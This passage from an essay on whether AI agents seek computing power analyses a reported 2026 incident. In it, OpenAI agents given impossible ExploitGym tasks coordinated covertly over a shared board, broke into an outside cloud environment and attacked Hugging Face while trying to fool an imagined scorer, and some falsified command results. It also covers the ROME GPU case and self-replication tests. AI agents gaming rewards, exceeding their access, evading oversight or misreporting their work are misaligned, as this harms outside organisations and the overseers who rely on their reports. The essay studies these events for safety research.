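By contrast, investigators could read a great deal of the reasoning of OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of why is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

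OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents given these impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages on a shared internal system, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

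The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They didn't just submit them, because they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject the answers. OpenAI had not included such a check, but much of what the agents did next, including the attack, was an attempt to understand or deceive the scorer they imagined.

Some of this activity resembles the hardware strategies on Arbital's list. The agents split up a large problem and moved its central planning to the agent with the most computing left. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, because the newcomer had a much larger budget left and could continue the research longer. The newcomer, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], divided the work among hundreds of agents and wrote about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was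 active. But the agents were using budgets that OpenAI had already given them, and passing work between agents didn't increase the total.

The agents also built a crude communication network in software. To send a file, they cut it into pieces small enough to post on the board. METR identified 5,855 files spread over more than a million entries, or about 180 entries per file. When the main list of entries reached 14 megabytes, agents began creating separate mailboxes so that each agent had less to read. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some started adding cryptographic signatures to their messages.

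Coordination also caused problems. Agents raised false alarms, overwrote each other's work, and in one case gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step. METR believes the group reached milestones a single agent probably couldn't have, but finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

The agents did gain access, without permission, to one outside computing resource, a cloud environment that another organisation had rented from the provider Modal. According to METR, it gave them more flexible internet access, and they later used it as a base for the attack. They used it mostly for its connection rather than its computing power.

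### Why the agents joined

METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. Each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
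| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials come closest to what the theory predicts, because they wanted means that could serve many purposes. One reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. Another had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service, noted that the other agents had not forbidden using them, and considered finding out what they gave access to. That would have been a step towards acquiring processors, but the agent was thinking about access, not about how much computing it could get.

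Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, though the investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The Decoder had earlier described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that learning how the scorer worked was a more important motive.

Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks, to get information for the others. Most of them had little of their computing budget left, but one with a very large budget agreed to end its run early, reasoning that its chance of success might already be close to zero. This agent treated computing as a means to a good score rather than as something it wanted for its own sake, and became willing to give it up once a good score seemed out of reach.

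Seeking reward for the task at hand therefore explains much of the record. The agents were trying to get a passing score, could not get one honestly, and looked for another way. OpenAI also contributed unintentionally by giving many of them impossible tasks and a way to notice each other. Training may explain why the agents were ready to cooperate. One researcher told METR that they had been trained to work with other agents in some settings, though METR did not investigate this.

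Some of the agents' choices also look like reasoned means to an end. For example, one agent considered a plan that might have revealed more about the scorer, but dropped it after estimating that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might have a more than 20 per cent chance of ruining the agent's own task. Imitation of human text doesn't easily account for a calculation this specific, though it could have influenced how the agents talked about their "collective". A model's written reasoning may still leave out part of what caused its behaviour.

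Outside researchers have examined this incident far more closely than the ROME case. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could cover, and it could remove confidential information.

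The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained command results that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not check that report.

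### What the agents obtained

The cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or limits differ in what the agents obtained and how well anyone has checked the accounts.

| Case | What the agent obtained or sought | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 | More time on the same machine | The developer |
| Network scan, 2026 | Parallel capacity for its task | A second-hand news report |
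| ROME, 2025 | Apparently money, by using GPUs | The developer |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Information, access and communication | Outside investigators with limited scope |

None of these agents is recorded seeking serial speed. This is weak evidence that they didn't value it, because an agent's tools rarely let it move its own language model to faster chips. There is also no recorded case in which an agent clearly tried to get processors for its own thinking and its reasoning was clear. The ROME team reports that an agent used GPUs, but doesn't show why. METR shows why many agents acted, but those agents were mainly trying to learn about a scorer.

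The public record is also too incomplete to show how often AI agents seek computing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Other incidents may go unnoticed. The ROME team learned of the mining from a firewall, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Legitimate requests for computing would rarely appear in these reports, because an agent that asks its user for a larger machine and gets one doesn't cause an incident.

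### Tests of getting and seeking

Researchers can test whether a model can obtain computing power. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of tests covering the steps an AI system would need to take to copy itself to other machines. The best models could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

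Those models are now well out of date, so the results don't show the limits of current systems. The network-scanning agent needed only its operator's account to rent 240 virtual processors. OpenAI's agents gained the use of an outside machine without such an account, though they worked as a large group and, according to OpenAI, under reduced safeguards. A current agent that already has credentials and a budget can probably rent ordinary computing easily. Running a frontier model on rented hardware is much harder, because the agent would also need the model's weights and enough GPUs to hold them.

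RepliBench measures ability, since the researchers told the models what to obtain. A test of inclination has to leave the choice to the agent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this with their tempting shortcuts, which the models seldom took. However, an agent can want more computing and still be unwilling to break a rule to get it.

Researchers could better test the hardware claim by letting an agent spend part of its budget on computing. It could buy faster text generation, extra copies of itself or a longer run, each at a stated price. Some of its tasks would be long chains of dependent steps, some would split easily into parts that can run in parallel, and some would gain nothing from more computing. An agent that bought speed for the chains, copies for the parallel tasks and nothing for the rest would be treating computing as a means to its goals. If it bought the same amount for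 every task, a habit from training would be a more likely explanation.
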